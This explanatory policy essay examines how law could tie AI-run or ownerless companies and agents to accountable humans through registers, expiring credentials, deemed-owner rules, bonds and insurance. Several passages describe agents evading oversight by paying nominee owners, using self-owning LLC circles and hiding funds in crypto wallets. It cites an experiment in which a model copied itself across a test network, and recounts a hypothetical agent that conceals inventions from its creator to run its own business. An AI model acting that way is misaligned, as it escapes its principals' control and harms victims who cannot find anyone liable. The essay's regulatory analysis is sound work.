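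Delaware's draft would make copying slow and expensive within the sandbox. Each new business idea needs its own application, which can take 30 days or more, and each company needs its own capital. If the minimum were $50,000, a thousand AICs would have to hold $50 million in cash and pay $1 million a year in tax. A capital requirement discourages copying even if regulators never discover that the companies are connected.

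But the sister companies wouldn't have to be AICs. The draft limits what an AIC may pay its member, but a transfer to an ordinary LLC that the agent had registered would not count as such a payment. Creditors can often recover assets that a debtor moved to avoid paying them, though they have to sue for each transfer, and a program could make new transfers faster than courts could reverse old ones.

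The Marshall Islands scenario also depends on bank accounts, which are harder to get in large numbers than companies. An M-corp with American customers usually needs an account, and very few of the firms in Sharman's experiment would supply one anonymously. A program could register a thousand companies in a week and still be unable to open a thousand accounts. The scenario is most plausible for businesses that take payment in crypto, and genuine payments between agents are still tiny. The problem could become serious, but governments have some time to prepare for it.

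### One accountable human for each company

Hoel and Aguirre propose requiring every company that is registered or does business in a jurisdiction to have at least one identifiable human who really controls it and is responsible for what it does. They also want a national registry of which human supervises each AI agent, and a ban on AI systems reasoning in forms people can't read. Updated international standards against money laundering could cut M-corps off from banks.

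The readable reasoning would serve as evidence. Corporate guilt often depends on what employees intended, and an M-corp's intentions might be hard to find among millions or even billions of documents. The presumption of intent in Delaware's draft deals with part of this problem more simply, but it would not help a prosecutor find a human who knew about the crime.

Unlike the Delaware draft, this remedy would rule out the circle of companies, because neither company in the circle has a human in control. The draft's "member representative" would not satisfy the remedy, since that person needs only an address, an email account and a telephone number. The remedy would also cover foreign companies, which the draft does not.

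Markovic reports that Hoel and Aguirre have not worked out how far one jurisdiction could go in restricting companies formed elsewhere, or how to stop people from taking money to pose as the accountable human.

The second question may be the harder one. Nominee directors already lend their names to many ordinary companies at once. Limiting the number of companies per person would help, as would serious personal penalties, which would make nominees expensive. A regulator could occasionally order the named person to halt the company for an hour. A nominee without the necessary passwords would fail unless the program running the company cooperated. A competent program would cooperate, so the test would catch careless arrangements more reliably than careful ones.

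Under a California law in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the AI caused the harm on its own. The law helps victims only once they have found someone to sue.

Even a real accountable human would not fully solve the problem for the inclusion argument. That person would have control and liability, but Hoel and Aguirre's rule does not require anyone to receive the profits. A company could pay its accountable human a modest salary and reinvest everything else for ever. People would have a veto over the company, a large improvement on having none, but would get little of the money.

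### The argument that a ban would send companies offshore

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez reply to critics that autonomous commerce is already technically possible, so the only open question is where it will happen. If the United States does not create a careful legal framework for it, they expect it to move abroad and onto anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach.

The risk that companies would register elsewhere is a good argument against banning those that are run by AI but have human owners. Their owners want contracts, bank accounts and customers who trust them, so most would probably accept capital requirements and supervision in exchange for legal certainty. If Delaware turned them away, some would go to a place that asked for less, as Argentina might soon do.

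The argument is much weaker for ownerless agents. Someone who wants to launch an agent that no one can stop would avoid a sandbox that requires companies to swear that their agents can be shut off, and so would an owner who wants to stay hidden. The sandbox would mostly attract companies that were never likely to lose their owners, and Delaware would learn little about the others from their good behaviour.

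Giving AI-run companies a recognised legal form could still help indirectly, because banks and suppliers could then more easily refuse to deal with those that lacked it. A company would gain little by moving offshore if it could not rent servers, take card payments or sell to Americans. LoPucki suggests that governments could also shut such companies out and seize their property. Hoel and Aguirre also leave open how well this would work against thousands of copies.

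The Delaware draft would give supervised companies a liability shield and exemptions from some rules, but it has no penalty for running a company with software outside the sandbox. A founder who disliked the sandbox's conditions could still use an ordinary Delaware LLC, without going offshore.

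## Beneficial ownership registers as a model for tying agents to people

Delaware's draft requires disclosure of who owns an AI-run company, but not of who owns that owner. Governments have spent years trying to close the same gap for ordinary companies, because criminals hide money behind chains of shell companies. Their main tool is a register of beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control each company, even if the paperwork names someone else. Hoel and Aguirre want a register of the humans who supervise AI agents, and others have worked out in more detail how one could operate.

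### How the rules find the person behind a company

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, tells banks to look for a company's beneficial owner in this order:

1. Ownership: find every natural person who owns more than a set share of the company, often 25 per cent, directly or through other companies.
2. Control by other means: if nobody owns that much, or the owners may not really be in charge, find anyone who controls the company in some other way, such as through a right to appoint its managers or a private agreement with its shareholders.
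3. Senior managing official: if that search fails too, record the person who runs the company, such as its chief executive.

Companies often own other companies, so the ownership step can require calculating a person's indirect share. One common method is to multiply the shares along the chain. A woman who owns 60 per cent of a company that owns 50 per cent of another has an indirect share of 30 per cent in the second company, which puts her above the threshold.

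The table applies the steps to Bayern's devices, assuming that the founder has really left.

| Company run by software | Ownership | Control by other means | Senior managing official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-member LLC | It has no owners | Only a program | Nobody, unless the company hires someone |
| Two LLCs that own each other | Each company leads back to the other | Only a program | Nobody, unless a company hires someone |
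| LLC with 1,000 powerless members | Each member has about 0.1 per cent | Only a program | Nobody, unless the company hires someone |

The control step is the most useful of the three because it covers founders who only pretend to leave. A founder who can still log in to the server, or who kept a copy of the agent's private key, controls the company by other means. But an investigator has to know about the login or the key, and neither appears in any company document. If the founder has no such access, the investigator will find only a program, and the rules require a natural person.

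Under the fallback, the bank then records the name of someone who is not an owner. FATF included the fallback for companies whose shares are spread so widely that no one investor has control, and where the chief executive does run the company. A software-run company could hire a lawyer as its manager under an operating agreement that obliges the lawyer to carry out the program's decisions. The lawyer's name would go on the bank's form, and nobody reading it could tell that the search for an owner had failed. A register of agents would do better to record the failure and treat it as a reason to refuse registration.

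### The American register and its repeal

The United States built the largest register of this kind, then dropped nearly all the companies it covered. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, and from January 2024 companies had to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes unit. Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz (2026), in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, put the number of companies covered at about 32 million. Courts temporarily blocked the rule nationwide. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, which left about 20,000 foreign companies still required to report.

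FinCEN made the exemption permanent in August 2026 and will delete what Americans had already reported, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued on 27 October to restore the rule and stop the deletion, but the exemption remains in force, according to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026). One of the lead plaintiffs expects FinCEN to purge the data by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026).

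Opponents of the Act object to its cost and its reach. More than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court in June to hear a challenge to its constitutionality, arguing that regulating companies is a matter for the states (Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026)). The West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey leads multistate coalition to protect small businesses* cites FinCEN's estimate that 32.6 million small businesses would spend more than 150 million hours and nearly $30 billion on compliance over two years, or about $920 each. Many firms could afford this, but one person may run dozens of AI agents, so a register of agents would have to cost far less per entry.

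The repeal removes a check that might have exposed software-run companies. An American LLC with no members now reports nothing to FinCEN. A company from the Marshall Islands that registers to do business in the United States must still name its foreign owners, but not its American ones. If it had no owners, its filing would look the same as if Americans owned all of it.

States could fill part of the gap. New York's LLC Transparency Act, the first state law of its kind, is now in force, though Pillsbury (2026) notes that it covers less than legislators intended. Banks must still ask about beneficial owners when a company opens an account, but Bisanz and colleagues point out that FinCEN is legally required to revise that rule too and has not yet done so.

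### Public access in Europe and identity checks in Britain

A European Union directive of 2018 opened member states' registers to everyone. On 22 November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that provision in a case from Luxembourg. It held that letting anybody look up a company's owners interfered seriously with their privacy and went further than fighting money laundering required. Several countries then closed their registers to the public. Under a 2024 directive, the authorities keep full access, while journalists, campaigners and people about to do business with a company can gain access by showing a legitimate interest. Member states had until July 2026 to put these rules into national law.

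Britain has kept its register public. Since 2016, companies have had to list their "people with significant control", which normally means anyone with more than 25 per cent of the shares or votes. For years the registry, Companies House, accepted almost anything people typed in. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness analysed the data and found that about 335,000 companies had reported having no such person. That can be legitimate, for example if five shareholders own 20 per cent each. But more than 300 companies appeared to own themselves through a circle of other companies, much as Bayern's pair of LLCs would.

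Companies House has since gained the power to question and reject filings. From 18 November 2025, new directors had to prove their identity, either online or through an authorised firm, and existing directors and owners had to do the same over the next year. These checks should remove invented people from the register. They will do much less to stop nominees, real people who lend their names for money, because nominees can pass the checks with their own passports.

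### Whether intermediaries ask who their customer is

Registers depend heavily on the firms that set up companies for clients. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries, asking for a company that could not be traced to them. Sharman's earlier test had covered only 54 firms. They varied the emails at random. Some senders came from low-risk countries, while others had a profile that suggested corruption or the financing of terrorism. Some emails mentioned the international rules, and some offered extra money to avoid them.

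In 48 per cent of replies, firms did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent they did not ask for any identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Firms were no more careful when reminded of the rules, and were less careful when offered a premium. They were more cautious with customers who seemed to have links to terrorism.

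The percentages cover only replies, and a firm that ignored the email may have been quietly refusing. Some firms might also have asked for documents later, before completing a sale. The result still matters for AI agents because they can send thousands of emails at almost no cost. If each firm that replied had an independent 22 per cent chance of asking for nothing, an agent with ten replies would have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such firm.

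More recent evidence suggests that laws have improved faster than practice. In 2022 FATF reported that 52 per cent of the countries it had assessed had the necessary laws on beneficial ownership, but only 9 per cent were applying them effectively. A 2023 study by Arun Advani and colleagues examined Britain's separate register of foreign companies that own property. It found that the public still could not see who really owned about 71 per cent of the properties held through overseas shell companies, partly because the law kept details of trusts private.

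FATF also tightened its standard in 2022 to require nominees to declare that they are acting for someone else. Good figures are lacking on how many registered owners are paid nominees, because a successful nominee looks exactly like an owner. An honest nominee for an AI agent would have to declare that they are acting for a program, but a nominee who has never met the client might not know that.

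### The A-corp, a company that acts only by certificate

Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which AI systems would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court. Its founder would have to disclose the owners, and a sale of the company would take effect only once it was registered, as with land sales in many places.

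An A-corp could act only through a digital certificate. The human owner would give the company's private key to an AI manager, which could use it to spend the company's money and sign contracts. The manager could also issue weaker credentials to other agents. One agent might be allowed to read network settings but change nothing, while another could spend up to $100. An action without a valid credential would not legally count as the company's.

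A public register would store the matching public keys and could list the limits of each credential. Today, a bank dealing with an ordinary LLC looks it up in the state register, finds out who manages it and contacts those people, sometimes asking for notarised papers. For an A-corp, software could check in a fraction of a second that an agent represents the company and has authority to place, say, a $10,000 order. Browsers already verify the identity of websites in a similar way.

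Requiring human owners would rule out both a company with no members and a circle of companies that own one another, which makes the proposal stronger than Delaware's draft. Owners would normally have limited liability, but courts could hold them personally liable if they had underfunded the A-corp or used it for fraud. Arbel and colleagues defend limited liability partly because it would encourage people to register.

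They doubt that encouragement would be enough, and want the law eventually to require registration for agents that act in public. Some people harmed by an agent, such as a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car, have no chance to check its credentials first. Agents can also lie about who they represent, and some of their customers prefer not to know. The law would therefore have to require agents to show a credential and businesses to check it. A business that did not check might share liability for the harm.

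The A-corp works less well for agents that lose their owners later. Suppose the dead woman had put her newsletter into one. The register would still name her, and the software would still have a valid key. Her heirs would become the recorded owners only if they knew about the company and told the registrar. Every customer's verification would succeed, although nobody was receiving the money.

### A register whose credentials expire

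*Law at the Speed of AI* addresses this problem more directly with a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would register each AI agent under an identified legal person, along with machine-readable documents that set out what the agent may do. Software would check every significant action against those documents before allowing it. An agent set up to act on its own behalf could not be registered, because registration would require unambiguous ownership.

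AULA credentials are valid for a limited time. An agent can also have a "call-home clause", which requires it to make contact at set intervals. In one example, the agent must call five times every 24 hours to ask how many cinema tickets to buy, and buys none if nobody answers. An agent that misses too many calls loses its authority, and every business in the scheme should then refuse it. An owner could also revoke the agent's credential early, which would cancel the credentials of any sub-agents that depended on it.

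This would catch the newsletter only if renewing the credential required something that only a living person could do, such as an identity check in front of a camera. AULA defines calling home as contacting the "control plane", the system that stores the agent's current legal status. If that system renewed the credential automatically, the newsletter could call home for decades after its owner's death. A yearly identity check would probably be often enough for a newsletter, while an agent that managed millions of dollars might need one every month.

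AULA also has a gap, because it would accept a company as an agent's owner. One of a pair of LLCs that own each other could therefore register an agent. The A-corp avoids this by requiring the chain of ownership to end with a human, and *Law at the Speed of AI* would need the same rule. The A-corp, in turn, would benefit from credentials that expire.

Neither system exists at national scale. AULA is being tested in simulation, but the results have not appeared yet. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, Estonia is testing identity codes for AI agents, and Singapore is considering a national register. The EU already has a register for high-risk AI systems, but it lists each system and its provider and does not track what an agent later does. The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed several levels of registration, the highest of which would require a bond, money set aside to pay for harm.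 A bond would help when an agent's owner has vanished, because victims could be paid without anyone finding the owner.

### An unregistered agent at a bank, a cloud provider and a shop

Suppose a country required AI agents to be registered to human owners, with yearly renewal, and an agent without a valid credential tried to do business there.

A bank would probably refuse to open an account for an agent with no owner, since one more check would fit into what banks already do. Under current American rules, a company opening an account must name anyone who holds 25 per cent or more of its equity, and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. A software-run LLC could leave the ownership section blank and name a hired manager. With a register, the bank would also ask for the agent's credential and find none. An agent that opened its account before losing its owner would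 be harder to catch, because the bank would notice only if it repeated the check. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that some banks have already begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised.

A cloud provider has less experience with such checks and more reason to skip them. Arbel and colleagues expect sellers of computing power to prefer registered agents because an A-corp, unlike an unregistered agent, can make an enforceable contract. That matters for a large order on credit, but hardly for a customer who pays $28 in advance for a month's hosting. The provider would need a legal duty to check, with a serious penalty for failing to do so.

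Even a large penalty might not deter every host. Suppose a host has 1,000 unregistered agents that each pay $28 a month, and a quarter of that is profit. It makes $7,000 a month from them. A 1 per cent chance each month of a $1 million fine costs $10,000 a month on average, so the business isn't worth the risk. But if other hosts refuse these agents, this one can charge more. At double the price it would make $35,000 a month, and the same fine would no longer be enough to deter it. Enforcement would have to become stricter as more hosts complied.

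A shop is the weakest of the three barriers. Under the A-corp proposal, people who buy things for themselves would face no new checks, so an unregistered agent could fill in an ordinary online order form as a person, and the shop would have no good way to tell. Requiring everyone to prove that they are human would prevent this, but it would be a heavy burden just to keep agents from buying ordinary goods. It makes more sense to put the duty to check on the payment company, because an agent that pays with a card needs an account somewhere. An agent that pays in crypto may still escape both checks.

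A register would also do little about an agent that steals what it needs. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites an Anthropic experiment in which a freely available AI model copied itself to all eight computers on a test network in four out of five attempts. The researchers had made breaking in trivially easy, so the experiment shows what a model can do once inside a network but does not measure how often it would get in. A copy running on a hacked computer pays no host and needs no credential until it tries to buy or sell something. But it cannot build up much wealth in the ordinary economy without one, so registration would limit such agents even if it could not stop them from running.

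### Privacy

A register that names the human behind every agent would reveal much more than a register of companies, because people may soon use agents to find a doctor, look for a new job or give to a political party. Arbel and colleagues would protect owners' privacy with a system like credit cards, in which a shop would see a valid credential but not the owner's name, which investigators could obtain if they needed it. AULA's public register would also omit names, though the registrar would know them.

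Even if an agent hides its owner's name, shops that see the same company number can combine their records to build a detailed profile of one customer. A single delivery address may then be enough to identify that person. The agent could use a different number with each business, while the registrar keeps the list that connects them. This would protect people from shops but not from the registrar, whose database would attract hackers and governments that want to watch their critics. The European ruling suggests that judges would examine such a database closely, even if the public could not search it.

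### Whether the named person is in control

The easiest way around either design would be to pay a nominee. An agent could offer someone $100 a month to register as its owner. Limited liability keeps the price low, because a nominee who had invested nothing would usually have little to lose. Werbach's bond would raise the price only if nominees had to post it with their own money, and the agent could secretly give them the money.

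But a nominee owner is riskier for an agent than a nominee director, because an owner has a right to the company's profits and a director doesn't. Suppose the A-corp has $200,000 in the bank. The nominee could go to the bank or a court as the registered owner and claim the money. The nominee might have promised in a private contract never to do this, but the company that would have to enforce the contract belongs to the nominee. The agent could try to protect itself with a second A-corp registered to someone else, but that person would have the same temptation. Making someone the legal owner can therefore give the agent a real principal, even if nobody intended it.

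That would not happen if the $200,000 were in a crypto wallet and only the agent had the key. For the purposes of the inclusion argument, the agent would have no owner, even if its entry in the register were perfect.

A registrar could test whether a company's named owner really controls it by making the owner prove they can take money out. Once a year it might ask an owner to move a tenth of the company's cash, wherever it is held, to the owner's personal bank account for a month. Most honest owners would find this a nuisance, and companies short of cash would need an exemption. A program running a company with $200,000 in cash could pass by cooperating, but it would have to trust someone it pays $1,200 a year to return $20,000. If the named owner could not make the transfer or did not answer, the registrar would have good reason to suspect that the agent had no principal. The law would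 then need a rule for who should become the agent's owner.

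## Rules that would deem someone the owner of an unowned agent

Most abandoned agents already have a legal owner, because property law rarely leaves anything without one. When a person dies, their creditors have first claim on what they left. The rest goes to the people named in the will or, without a will, to relatives in an order set by statute. If there are no relatives, the state normally takes it. When a company dissolves, its creditors are usually paid first, and its shareholders or members get what remains. In England, anything the company still owns when it dissolves goes to the Crown, which can refuse it.

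The dead woman's creditors would therefore be paid before her heirs. If she owed a bank $30,000, the bank could claim the newsletter's accumulated income before the heirs could.

American states also have laws for forgotten money. A bank that has heard nothing from a customer for several years must generally hand the balance to the state, which keeps it for the owner. This works only if the bank notices that the account has been forgotten, and it may not notice with the newsletter's account because money goes in and out every week. If an agent has the only copy of the private key to its funds, there is no bank to report them.

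Under the common law, whoever takes control of an object that its owner has deliberately abandoned normally becomes its new owner. If an agent's launcher has truly renounced it, the agent might therefore belong to the first person to take control of it. The launcher would still be liable for any harm the agent had already done.

These rules often produce only a nominal owner. Lawmakers could go further and designate a deemed owner, a person whom the law treats as an agent's owner because of a specified link to it, even if that person disclaims ownership.

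### Software that a court said nobody could own

A 2024 American ruling suggests that some software may have no legal owner. It concerned Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that hide where cryptocurrency came from. Each user pays a standard amount into a shared pool and later uses a password to withdraw it to a new address. If thousands of people use the pool, an observer cannot easily match withdrawals to deposits. In 2020 the developers permanently gave up control of at least 20 of the contracts, after which nobody could change or remove them.

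The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022 for helping to launder stolen money. Reuters' *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* puts the share stolen by Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group, at more than $455 million. Six users sued. The main statute allowed the government to block "property" in which a foreign person had an interest, and in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* a federal appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable smart contracts were not property. Property has to be something a person can own, and an owner can keep other people from using it, which nobody could do with these contracts. A lower court had compared them to a vending machine, but the appeals court rejected the comparison because a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains.

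The U.S. Department of the Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025 and argued in its *Notice* (2025) that the case was moot. But DL News reports that the Treasury described the removal as its own choice, which suggested that it might impose the sanctions again. The users still wanted a judgment, and in April the trial judge ruled that the sanctions had been unlawful and barred the government from enforcing them, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025).

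The ruling probably covers few AI agents. It interprets one word in sanctions law and did not decide who owned the money in the pools. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit rules OFAC cannot sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the reasoning would not seem to apply where a group keeps some control over its software. An agent on a rented server is more like the vending machine, since the host can unplug it even if secure hardware hides what it is doing. An agent could keep its money in an unchangeable smart contract, but today's AI models are far too large to run on a blockchain, so the agent would still have to run on a computer that somebody owns.

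The case suggests that a statute letting the state seize "ownerless property" might fail against an ownerless agent if a court did not consider its software property. A statute that made people answerable for programs they had launched would avoid that argument, because it would not depend on the software being property.

### Accession, first possession and bounties

Fagan would use two old rules of property law to find owners for AI agents. If someone can trace an agent to its source, accession gives the agent to whoever owns that source. If nobody can trace it, first possession gives it to the first person to take control of it. Fagan borrows the legal scholar Thomas Merrill's comparison of accession to a magnet and first possession to a race.

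Accession is why a landowner owns the crops that grow on the land and a depositor owns the interest on a deposit. Fagan accepts that an AI agent is a less obvious case, because it may run thousands of miles from its creator and do something its creator never thought of.

In Fagan's main example, a company called Parent, Inc. builds a program called Orphan AI and tells it to generate profit. The program searches patent databases for inventions that could connect existing ones, drafts the patents and sells licences. Orphan AI finds several promising inventions but does not report them to Parent. Instead, it sets up its own company, Orphan, Inc., which uses them to make medical diagnostic software and keeps the profits. Fagan doubts that such a company could lawfully exist today, but assumes for the example that it could.

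Fagan would give Orphan, Inc. to Parent. The software depends entirely on inventions that belong to Parent, so Parent could sue for their unauthorised use anyway. Fagan also relies on the rule for mixed goods, under which the product belongs to whoever supplied the more valuable ingredient. Orphan AI did the research and the selling, but Fagan considers Parent's creation of Orphan AI the more valuable contribution. The philosopher David Hume, however, suggested that one part of a combined object might count for more because its existence is more separate and independent, which could favour Orphan, Inc.

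Fagan breaks the tie on economic grounds, arguing that Parent will invest more in tools like Orphan AI if it can keep everything they produce, so the law should not split the profits. This argument works well for income that Parent could foresee, but less well for income from a secret medical software business, because money that nobody expected cannot have persuaded anyone to invest. Fagan uses the same logic for losses, arguing that accidentally losing an agent does not discourage people from creating agents, because they don't expect it to happen.

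A better reason to choose Parent is that one owner would then get both the profits and the liabilities. Otherwise, Parent could claim a runaway agent that had made $2 million and disown one that owed $2 million. Fagan suggests that courts could hold Parent strictly liable for the harm Orphan AI does, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

If an agent is untraceable, Fagan would assign ownership based on where it is running. An agent on a private server that only one firm can use probably came from inside that firm, so the firm should own it. An agent on Amazon's cloud should go to the first person to get past the agent's encryption, rather than to Amazon, which did nothing to attract it and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Fagan likes the encryption test because it is easy to check, and because that person can always sell the agent to someone who would make better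 use of it.

Breaking into an agent on someone else's server is usually a crime, so Fagan would change hacking laws to allow it when the agent has no owner. That exception would be dangerous without a further safeguard, because any hacker could claim to have thought the agent was ownerless. The law could require finders to apply for a court order first, and the court could publish a notice and wait a few months for an owner to come forward. The notice would also protect the heirs of the woman with the newsletter, since a finder who wants her business has no incentive to look for them.

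Some agents would not be worth capturing. If breaking the encryption costs $20,000, an agent with $50,000 in its wallet will attract finders, but one with $5,000 will not. Suppose the agent with $5,000 runs a scam that costs its victims $100,000 a month. A $16,000 bounty would make capturing it slightly profitable, and would be much less than the victims lose each month. Fagan suggests that governments or charities pay such bounties.

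Bounties meant to stop nuisance agents can also encourage people to launch them. If launching one costs $500 and capturing it earns $16,000, some people will launch agents just to capture them. First possession has a similar problem even without a bounty. An owner who has hidden for years to avoid tax could "find" the agent and become its lawful owner. The law could reduce both problems by making every finder pay back taxes out of the agent's assets, and by refusing bounties to anyone linked to the launcher.

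Fagan opposes making the government the default owner, because it would not control an agent until it captured it and, without competitors, would have little reason to hurry. But the government could own the agent and still pay private finders. English law does something similar with buried treasure, which belongs to the Crown although the finder usually gets a reward. For the inclusion argument, government ownership with rewards would be better than letting finders keep the agents they catch. The best finders would probably be a few specialists with excellent AI agents of their own, while money that goes to the state can benefit everyone.

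### Launcher, developer or host

Legislators in at least two American states have proposed rules that would deem someone the owner. The Ohio General Assembly's *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, which was still in a House committee in March 2026, would bar AI systems from owning anything. Their assets would go to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". The Missouri Senate's *SB 859* has an almost identical clause.

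That wording could describe the launcher, the developer and perhaps the host whose computer runs the agent. If an agent had $1 million, all three might claim it. The bills need an order of priority, and the best candidate is whoever can prevent harm, pay for it and be found easily.

| Candidate | Power to prevent harm | Ability to pay | Ease of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher | High before launch, and afterwards if there is an off switch | Often low | Low if the launcher is anonymous |
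| Developer | Moderate, through training and by refusing access to its model | Usually high for large companies | High |
| Host | High once it knows about the problem | High for big cloud companies, low for small hosts | Usually high once someone traces the agent to its server |

The launcher should be deemed the owner before anyone else, because the launcher decides the agent's purpose, how much money it starts with and whether anyone keeps an off switch. Launchers also have less to gain from renouncing an agent if they will be deemed its owner anyway.

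A committee version of a Missouri House bill made the "deployer or user" responsible for harm, instead of the "owner or user". The new wording covers ownerless agents much better, since an agent can lose its owner but somebody must once have deployed it or the agent that created it. The Ohio bill relies mainly on users, as Strohacker explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*. A forum post, *Ohio House Bill 469*, points out that the bill does not define "user" or what it means to have "directed or employed" an AI. Without definitions, even a newsletter subscriber might count as a user.

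Finding out who launched an agent can be hard even if nobody is hiding. Arbel and colleagues imagine someone who taps "Yes" when an AI assistant offers to speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself and brings in agents from other companies, and together they use a defence contractor's network without permission. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan. Making the user the owner of every agent involved would be harsh. A fairer rule would make each company responsible for the agents it supplied, and the user responsible only for what a reasonable person would have expected.

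The developer is usually the easiest to find and the best able to pay. But developers often know little about a particular agent, and making them owners would give them the agents' assets as well as their liabilities, so the wealth of every unowned agent would go to a handful of AI companies. It would be better to make developers liable for defects in their models without giving them the agents' money. They could also have a duty to cut off an agent's access to their models once a court had found that it had no owner.

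The host is best able to stop an agent but often doesn't know what the agent is doing. If every host automatically owned any stray agent on its machines, hosts would have to inspect all their customers' programs, which would greatly reduce customers' privacy. An agent with copies on a hundred servers would also have a hundred owners. Hosts should have a narrower duty to preserve the evidence and switch off an agent when a court or regulator tells them to. Fagan's exception for a private server still makes sense, because a firm can reasonably know what runs on a computer that nobody else uses.

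### A launcher with too little to lose

Making the launcher the owner does not help much if the launcher is poor. Suppose someone with $20,000 wants to release an agent that should earn $8,000 in a year. The agent has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 million of damage, so the expected harm is $100,000. Proper testing would cost $5,000 and cut the chance to 0.1 per cent, which would save victims $90,000 on average.

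The launcher still has no financial reason to pay $5,000 for the tests. A court can take only the $20,000 the launcher has, so the expected loss without testing is 1 per cent of that, or $200. Using an LLC with $1,000 in it would reduce the expected loss to $10, if the court respected the company's limited liability. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, and Steven Shavell explained in 1986 how it leads people to take too little care and too many risks.

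Compulsory insurance can solve both parts of the problem if the insurer can check whether the launcher has done the tests. If the insurer charged only enough to cover its expected claims, insuring the agent for the full $10 million would cost $100,000 untested and $10,000 tested. The launcher would then prefer to test, but testing and insurance together would cost $15,000, more than the agent's $8,000 of income, so the launcher would not release the agent. This is the right result because even the tested agent's expected harm exceeds its income.

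A low insurance requirement can make people careful and still let them launch agents that do more harm than good. If the law required only $1 million of cover, the premium would be $10,000 without testing and $1,000 with it. The launcher would pay $6,000 for testing and insurance, release the agent and make about $2,000.

Lawmakers could require a bond instead of insurance. Someone with $20,000 cannot deposit $1 million, so a guarantee company would usually promise the money for a fee, and would need to make much the same checks as an insurer. An insurance policy usually ends when the premiums stop, which may happen soon after the owner dies. A cash bond has an important advantage for ownerless agents because the deposit remains. A regulator could also use the deposit to pay for finding the agent and shutting it down.

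Insurers would have trouble setting prices at first, because they have almost no record of harm by ownerless agents. Someone who launches an agent anonymously also wouldn't buy insurance just because the law required it, so hosts and payment companies would have to ask for proof of cover, perhaps through the same credentials that would link agents to people in a register.

### Developers of open-weight models

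The developer of an open-weight model can't cut off agents that run on downloaded copies, and it may not know who downloaded the model. But it can test the model before release and withhold it if it is unusually good at, say, breaking into computers.

Deeming such a developer to own every stray agent that used its model would be a heavy burden. Suppose people download a model a million times, one download in 10,000 leads to an ownerless agent, and each of those agents does $50,000 of harm. The developer would owe $5 million. A large company could pay that, but a university laboratory would probably stop releasing models. The rule would then protect victims partly by leaving the field to the richest companies, a drawback for people who worry about concentrated power.

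Highland County Press reports that a witness on the Ohio bill wanted an exemption for open-source developers, because he thought part of the bill could be "truly prohibitive" for them. The Missouri House of Representatives considered a bill under which developers would not be liable merely because someone misused their AI, as long as they had not been negligent and the design was not defective. That seems a fair standard for open-weight models too. It would make a developer liable for a reckless release, but not for an agent left without an owner because a stranger gave a safe model a wallet and then died.

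Someone who modifies an open-weight model may deserve more of the blame. If a launcher removes the model's safety training, the original developer's tests are no longer a good guide to how the agent will behave.

### Satellites and oil wells

The Liability Convention of 1972 stops countries from disowning the space objects they launch. A country is a "launching state" if it launches an object, pays for the launch, or provides the territory or facility. A launching state must compensate other countries for damage on the ground even if it wasn't careless. If several countries took part, the victim can demand the whole amount from any of them. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1981 to pay C$3 million.

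Two features of this system would work well for AI agents. Liability begins at launch and continues even if the launcher loses control, so a country can't escape it by abandoning a satellite. Governments must also pay for damage caused by private launches, which gives them a reason to supervise launch companies. The United States, for example, requires these companies to carry insurance.

But only a few hundred launches into orbit happen each year, and other governments can see them. Anyone can launch an AI agent from home, and the agent, unlike a satellite, can make a thousand copies of itself. The space rules show that law can impose lasting liability on a launcher, but they don't help identify who launched an agent.

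Abandoned oil wells show how a bond can fail. Companies that drill on federal land in the United States must deposit a bond to pay for plugging their wells if they disappear. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government, found in 2019 that bonds averaged $2,122 per well, while plugging a well and restoring the land cost about $20,000 to $145,000. The government had set the minimum bonds in the 1950s and 1960, and inflation had since eroded most of their value. A company could also cover all its federal wells in a state with a single $25,000 bond. In 2021 Congress set aside $4.7 billion to clean up abandoned wells, and in 2024 the government raised the minimum bonds.

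Most of all, AI regulators should avoid the single statewide bond, which gave a company with 100 wells only $250 of cover per well. If one $100,000 bond covered an AI agent and all its copies, and the agent made a thousand copies, there would be about $100 of cover per copy. The required bond should therefore rise with inflation, the number of copies and the money they control.

Oil companies have also sold old wells to small firms that later went bankrupt. A launcher could similarly sell a risky agent to an LLC with no money. Regulators sometimes make a well's previous owners pay if the current owner cannot, and a similar rule for agents would give sellers a reason to choose their buyers carefully.

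### What California's AB 316 changes

A narrower California law, AB 316 (now *Civil Code section 1714.46*), stops people who developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming its autonomy for harm.

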